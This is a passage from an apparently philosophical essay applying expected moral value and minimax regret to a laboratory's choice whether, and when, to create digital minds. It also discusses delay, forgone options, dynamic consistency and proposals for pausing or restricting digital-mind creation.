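The rival theories that Greaves and Ord test include two person-affecting views but not the procreation asymmetry. To resist totalism in large populations, a rival's objection must keep growing as the population grows. The asymmetry's objection does so when the minds might suffer, because more minds would mean more misery. Suppose the laboratory has a credence of q in totalism and 1 − q in the asymmetry, both on the common scale with k at 1. If the probability of flourishing is p, the expected moral value of creating N minds is

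N × [10qp − 4(1 − p)]

The number of minds changes the size of the result but not whether it is positive. When p is 50%, creating them is better only if q is above 40%, and when p is 90%, only if q is above about 4.4%. Any credence in totalism above zero is enough only when flourishing is certain. A laboratory's doubts about totalism can therefore affect its choice under expected moral value, while minimax regret on the same scale selects creating the minds for any q above zero.

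Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will see their result as a reason to reject expected moral value. These readers may object that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good should not decide what anybody does. Greaves and Ord reply that totalism is a serious theory that probably deserves a credence of at least 1%, and they compare acting on it to insuring a house against an unlikely fire. They find the objection stronger when expected moral value favours a vast population of lives barely above the critical level over a smaller population of excellent lives.

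Someone who uses minimax regret can't give this reply, because the rule treats a credence of 1% the same as one of one in a billion. A laboratory could instead put limits on its credences, as it did with the probability of flourishing, and use minimax expected regret. Suppose the chance of flourishing is 50% and the laboratory's credence in totalism is between 10% and 30%, with the rest in the asymmetry. The largest expected regret is then 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 for abstaining and 40 × 0.5 = 20 for creating, so the laboratory abstains.

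## Delay, learning and opportunities already missed

So far the laboratory has had to decide at once, but in practice it could wait and learn more. Suppose researchers promise to find out within a year whether the ten minds would flourish. The laboratory would then create the minds only if the researchers found that they would flourish, and the delay would lose 10 units of flourishing.

| Option | Value if the minds would flourish | Value if they would suffer | Largest regret |
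|---|---|---|---|
| Create now | 100 | −40 | 40 |
| Never create | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait a year, then create only on good news | 90 | 0 | 10 |

Waiting falls short of the best option by 10 if the minds would flourish and by 0 if they would suffer, so minimax regret selects it. A totalist who counts happiness and suffering equally and follows this rule therefore also chooses to wait.

This result depends on three conditions. First, the researchers must be able to find out, which is more plausible if McClelland is right that valence is the tractable part of the problem. Second, the laboratory must still be able to create the minds a year from now. If it might lose the chance, waiting could be worth 0 in the flourishing scenario, and the largest regret from waiting would be 100. Third, the laboratory must lose less than 40 from the delay, since 40 is the most it could lose by creating the minds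 now.

If the laboratory can split the population, it does better still by creating two minds now and the other eight if the news is good. It then loses 8 either way, because eight happy minds start a year late if the news is good and two miserable ones exist if it is bad. Under the rule, the laboratory would risk creating two miserable minds for the chance to give two minds an extra year of happiness, even though it could wait for the answer. Some of the experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad had a different reason to start small. They thought low-stakes work with early digital minds could build technical understanding and better institutions.

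For someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry, missing out on the 10 is not a loss to anyone. Waiting then has no regret, but never creating the minds has none either.

### When the answer fails to arrive

Now suppose the year passes and the researchers have no answer. They promise one for next year, and the same thing happens every year. Each year of waiting takes another 10 off the value of creating minds that flourish. After n failed years, creating the minds is worth 100 − 10n if they flourish and still −40 if they suffer. Waiting one more year is worth 90 − 10n if they would flourish and 0 if they would suffer, provided the researchers then have an answer.

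If the laboratory compares only the options still open, the best it can do in the flourishing scenario is to create the minds immediately. Waiting falls short of that by

(100 − 10n) − (90 − 10n) = 10

however many years have passed. Creating always has a largest regret of 40, so the laboratory waits again. After nine failed years, creating is worth only 10 in the good case, and one more year would use that up. Waiting and giving up then tie, and under either of them the ten minds never exist. The laboratory loses all 100 units through a series of decisions that each seemed to risk only 10.

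The laboratory could instead keep its missed options in the comparison. The best value in the flourishing scenario then stays at 100, the value of creating the minds at the start. Waiting has a regret of 100 − (90 − 10n), or 10(n + 1), in that scenario. Creating the minds now has a regret of 10n if they flourish and 40 if they suffer.

| Choice | Value of creating if the minds flourish | Regret of waiting, open options only | Regret of waiting, missed options included | Regret of creating, missed options included |
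|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Second | 90 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Third | 80 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Fourth | 70 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Fifth | 60 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Sixth | 50 | 10 | 60 | 50 |

The last three columns give the maximum regret across the two scenarios. When missed options are included, waiting has the lowest maximum regret at the first three choices, ties for the lowest at the fourth, and then has a higher one than creating. The laboratory stops waiting when the total loss from delay, including the coming year's, would exceed 40.

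Similar problems arise in other waiting and search decisions. *Minimax Perfect Stopping Rules* (2016) examines how to decide, without using probabilities, when to sell an asset. It defines a seller's "regret over the past" as the highest price so far minus the current price, and treats regret over the future separately. The laboratory's regret over the past is 10n, which it ignores if it looks only at the options still open. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) considers someone who opens boxes in search of a prize. If she reconsiders after an empty box, she treats the remaining boxes as a new problem, much as the laboratory treats each year as the first.

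### Two menus for one choice

Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, separate two menus that are the same in a one-off choice. One contains the options a person can still take. The other contains the options that set the standard of comparison. For an option f on the first menu,

largest regret of f = max over scenarios s of [(best value in s on the comparison menu) − v(f, s)]

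A "forgone opportunity" is a plan that was available at the start but that the chooser's own earlier actions have ruled out. The question is whether the menu of plans used to calculate regret should include forgone opportunities.

Their main example is a student with an exam in two days, which may turn out hard or easy. She can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both days. Suppose each day of play is worth 4 to her. If the exam is hard, two days of study earn an outstanding result worth 10, and no study earns a terrible one that costs her 7. (In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the values of the two days of play, g₁ is the reward and g₂ the penalty, the example requires p₁ + p₂ < g₁ < 2p₁ + p₂ and p₂ < g₂ < 2p₂.)

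| Plan | Value if the exam is hard | Value if it is easy | Largest regret on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 1 | 8 | 9 |

On the first day she decides to play and then study. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the comparison, the best remaining values are 4 if the exam is hard and 8 if it is easy. Her largest regret is then 4 if she studies and 3 if she plays, so she plays again, although she has learned nothing new about the exam. If she keeps the missed plan in the comparison, her largest regret is still 6 if she studies and 9 if she plays, so she studies as she intended.

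Halpern and Leung call her change of mind a preference reversal, which happens when a plan that was among the best no longer is, although it is still available. They prove that no reversal can happen if the comparison menu stays the same and the chooser gets no new information. Every plan then keeps its original regret, so losing some plans can't change the order of the others.

They also show that a chooser who forgets missed options can't always avoid reversals. Suppose two options remain. Option A is worth 1 in the first scenario and 2 in the second, and option B is worth 2.1 and 1. If the missed option was worth 3 and 0, the original plan was to take B. If it was worth 0 and 3, the plan was to take A. Someone who looks only at the two remaining options must make the same choice in both cases, and so departs from the original plan in one of them.

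### How learning brings reversals back

Even when missed options still count in calculating regret, new information can change a person's plan. In another version of the exam example, the exam can also be short or long, and after the first day the student learns whether it will be hard or easy. Halpern and Leung report that she can plan to study on the second day and then prefer to play, whether she learns that the exam will be hard or easy.

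The same thing can happen to the laboratory. Suppose it puts the chance that the minds would flourish at exactly 25%. Its expected regret is 25 if it abstains and 30 if it creates the minds, so it plans to abstain. It then runs a test that reports A or B with equal probability, but nobody knows how the reports relate to the minds' welfare. All the cases in which the minds flourish might come with report A, or none of them might. After seeing A, the laboratory can say only that the chance of flourishing is between 0 and 50%. The largest expected regret is now 50 for abstaining and 40 for creating, so it creates the minds. By the same reasoning, it would also create them after seeing B.

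The laboratory would therefore create the minds whatever the test result, even though it had planned to abstain and still has all the same options. If asked before the test, it would prefer not to see the result. Ordinary minimax regret, which doesn't use probabilities, can't produce quite this reversal. If creating the minds had the smaller maximum regret after every possible result, it would also have had the smaller maximum regret before the test.

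Halpern and Leung give a condition on beliefs that prevents such reversals, modelled on one that economists call rectangularity. Roughly, the chooser must allow every combination of the probabilities that might follow each report. Here that includes a 50% chance of flourishing after A and a 50% chance after B, and so a 50% chance overall. A laboratory that allowed anything from 0 to 50% would favour creating the minds from the start, so its plan and its later choice would agree. But it would have to give up its estimate of 25%, which may have been well supported.

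### The case for ignoring missed options

Consequentialists about sequences of choices think it is irrational to care about options that are no longer available. Halpern and Leung cite the economist Mark Machina, who describes this idea as "snipping" the decision tree at the present moment, throwing away the rest of the tree and choosing among the options still open.

The laboratory's fifth choice is a good argument for snipping. Creating is worth 60 or −40, and waiting is worth 50 or 0. A new laboratory with these options would wait. The older laboratory has the same options and evidence, but it creates because it has already lost 40 units of possible flourishing, which creating can't recover. If it somehow reached its tenth choice, it would create minds worth only +10 or −40, because the maximum regret is 90 for creating and 100 for giving up. A totalist should find this hard to accept,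 since the laboratory can affect only what happens from now on.

Snipping doesn't solve the problem of endless waiting, but the laboratory can address this by considering the possibility that no answer will arrive, instead of fully believing each new promise of one. If it plans to create the minds anyway when no answer comes, they may suffer, so waiting has a largest regret of 40, the same as creating now. If it plans to give up, waiting has a largest regret of 100. Either way, waiting no longer has a clear advantage in the first year.

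This overcorrects, because it gives a remote possibility of failure as much weight as a likely one. Limiting the probabilities helps. If the chance of no answer is at most one half and the laboratory would create the minds anyway, the largest expected regret of waiting is 20, so it waits. After several broken promises, the laboratory would have to raise that limit, which would make waiting look worse. This evidence about the researchers is a better reason to stop waiting than the losses from past delays.

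The laboratory also has to predict what it will do next year. Halpern and Leung call a chooser "sophisticated" if she works backwards and considers only plans that she will carry out. A sophisticated student knows that if she plays on the first day, she will play again on the second. She therefore compares studying on both days, which has a regret of 8, with playing on both days, which has a regret of 9, and starts studying immediately. Likewise, a laboratory that expects to keep waiting for an answer that never comes should treat waiting as equivalent to never creating digital minds.

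Halpern and Leung mention a compromise in which missed options count for less, perhaps less still if the chooser gave them up long ago. If every missed option had half weight, waiting would win seven times in the example and tie at the eighth choice. The example provides no reason to choose one half over any other weight. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, find that regret about past choices can make people either excessively conservative or inclined to make up for missed opportunities. This finding describes how people behave and doesn't justify either pattern.

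### A rule designed to keep to its plan

A method for making choices is dynamically consistent if the person using it still wants to follow the original plan when the time comes. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) argue that minimax regret often fails this test when researchers use it to choose a rule before they see their data.

They take an example from Stoye. A trial assigns 1,100 people to an old or a new treatment by tossing a fair coin. By an extraordinary fluke, 1,000 get the old treatment, which works for 550 of them, and 100 get the new one, which works for 99. The minimax-regret rule calculates

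100 × (0.99 − 0.5) − 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 49 − 50 = −1

and keeps the old treatment because the result is negative. Almost anybody who saw success rates of 99% and 55% would switch to the new one.

Minimax-regret rules are the best response to a "least favourable prior", a probability distribution that makes the problem as hard as possible. Under every such distribution in this trial, the two treatments' success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The estimated difference was 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. Anyone defending the rule after seeing the data would have to believe the difference was about 2.3 points, which the data make very implausible.

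An uneven split of this size would almost never happen, but Lim and Park find milder conflicts in a real experiment with 500 Saudi men. Telling participants how many other men supported women working outside the home raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23.5% to 32%. In 18 subgroups, following the minimax-regret rule would mean withholding this information even though a conventional test, at the 5% or 10% level, favours providing it. Many of these subgroups overlap, so the 18 cases aren't independent.

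Lim and Park's alternative looks at each possible set of data separately. For each one, the chooser finds the largest expected regret of an action over the beliefs she would then consider reasonable, comparing it only with actions still open. She then selects the plan for which

average over possible data of (largest expected regret given those data)

is smallest. This needs probabilities for the data but not for the scenarios themselves. If she is free to choose any plan, even the probabilities for the data don't affect what she does once she has seen them.

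In the test with reports A and B, the largest expected regret after either report is 40 for creating the minds and 50 for abstaining. The laboratory would therefore plan from the start to create them, and would keep to that plan. As with rectangularity, it becomes consistent by ignoring its overall estimate of 25%. If the test is uninformative, that consistency isn't worth losing the estimate, and the laboratory would do better to ignore the test. Lim and Park's rule allows this because it leaves open how the chooser forms her beliefs after seeing the data.

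Minimax regret doesn't settle how long to wait either. By design, it excludes options that have already been missed, so a laboratory that applied it afresh each year and believed each new promise could keep postponing the decision.

### Provisional prevention

Several proposals about digital minds resemble the option of waiting. Saad, who co-wrote the expert survey, defends one in *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*. He argues that policy should prevent the creation of digital minds only while certain conditions hold. His reasons for prevention include widespread indifference to how such minds would fare, ignorance of what would be good for them, and tension between keeping AI systems safe and treating them well. All of these could fade, which would make the case for prevention much weaker.

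Saad describes four kinds of conditions for ending prevention, but doesn't commit to any particular condition. Some concern risk, such as a low enough chance of large-scale suffering. Some are technological, such as tools that reliably monitor how a system feels. Others are epistemic, such as evidence that the minds' lives would be positive in expectation, or societal, such as institutions able to protect the minds' basic interests. He suggests stricter conditions if the transition would be hard to reverse, and a mechanism for adjusting them as evidence comes in. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes prevention from policies that aim at protection and at integration, and Saad thinks the conditions for ending prevention would differ depending on which of these replaces it.

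The epistemic conditions correspond to the researchers' answer. If they are never met, a provisional policy prevents digital minds just as a permanent ban would. The repeated example suggests asking at the outset how much total delay would be too much. If the comparison includes missed options, the limit is the most that could be lost by creating the minds, which is 40 units, or four years of delay.

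The four-year figure is short only because the example assumes that each year of delay loses a tenth of everything at stake. If digital minds could flourish for billions of years, as Bostrom's figures suggest, a year's delay would lose a tiny fraction of the total. At 0.001 units a year, the loss would take 40,000 years to reach 40 units. A totalist could therefore support a long delay, provided it eventually ended.

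### Pauses, bans and the risk of permanence

Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues for a pause in *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*. She used to work on wild animal welfare and, like Dung, thinks wild animals' feelings are easier to infer than a computer system's. Language models might feel good when they give the right answer, or they might have feelings unconnected to their words.

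Elmore concedes that people may never learn more about what created minds feel. If so, the first condition for waiting fails. This troubles a totalist more than her, because she accepts the procreation asymmetry. One commenter on her post adds that a pause on more advanced AI might not stop people from creating minds. They might run many more copies of weaker systems, and if those suffer, waiting has negative value in the suffering scenario. Elmore replies that it would still be better to stop advancing the frontier and gain time to learn.

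Another commenter objects on classical utilitarian grounds that enforcing a long moratorium would teach people to fear the creation of new kinds of life, and that those attitudes could outlast the ban. Elmore accepts that a pause might make it harder to create happy minds later, but sees no responsible way to encourage their creation now. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey leaned slightly towards a moratorium until 2040, but noted that it might never end.

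If a temporary ban might become permanent, waiting could forfeit all 100 units. Under minimax regret, including this scenario, however unlikely it is, raises the largest regret of waiting from 10 to 100, so creating now becomes the better choice, with a largest regret of 40. As with the torment scenario, ranges of probability give the objection a more sensible weight. Suppose the chance that the minds would flourish is between 20% and 80%, and the chance that the ban would become permanent is r. The largest expected regret is then 0.8 × (10 + 90r), or 8 + 72r, for waiting and 32 for creating now, so waiting is better if r is below one third.

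Creating digital minds may also be hard to undo. A third commenter on Elmore's post compares widespread AI with factory farming, which is hard to abandon because so much now depends on it. If useful but miserable systems spread before anyone discovered how they felt, the loss might be 400 instead of 40. As with torment and bliss, anyone who lists one kind of permanence should be willing to list the other. With both listed, the largest regrets are 400 for creating now and 100 for waiting, so the rule again selects waiting.

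Policy can also reduce the risk that a delay becomes permanent. A moratorium could expire on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it, which would put the burden on those who wanted more delay. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad argues that prevention comes in degrees and doesn't need a ban. Governments could tax systems according to how many signs of moral status they show, require licences for the most likely candidates, or require further evaluation before release when the signs are strong. These evaluations could also produce some of the evidence that makes waiting worthwhile. But they would give companies a motive to hide the signs, so Saad wants measures against gaming alongside them. And since the cheapest way to comply would often be to build systems that show no such signs, these policies could still leave happy digital minds uncreated.
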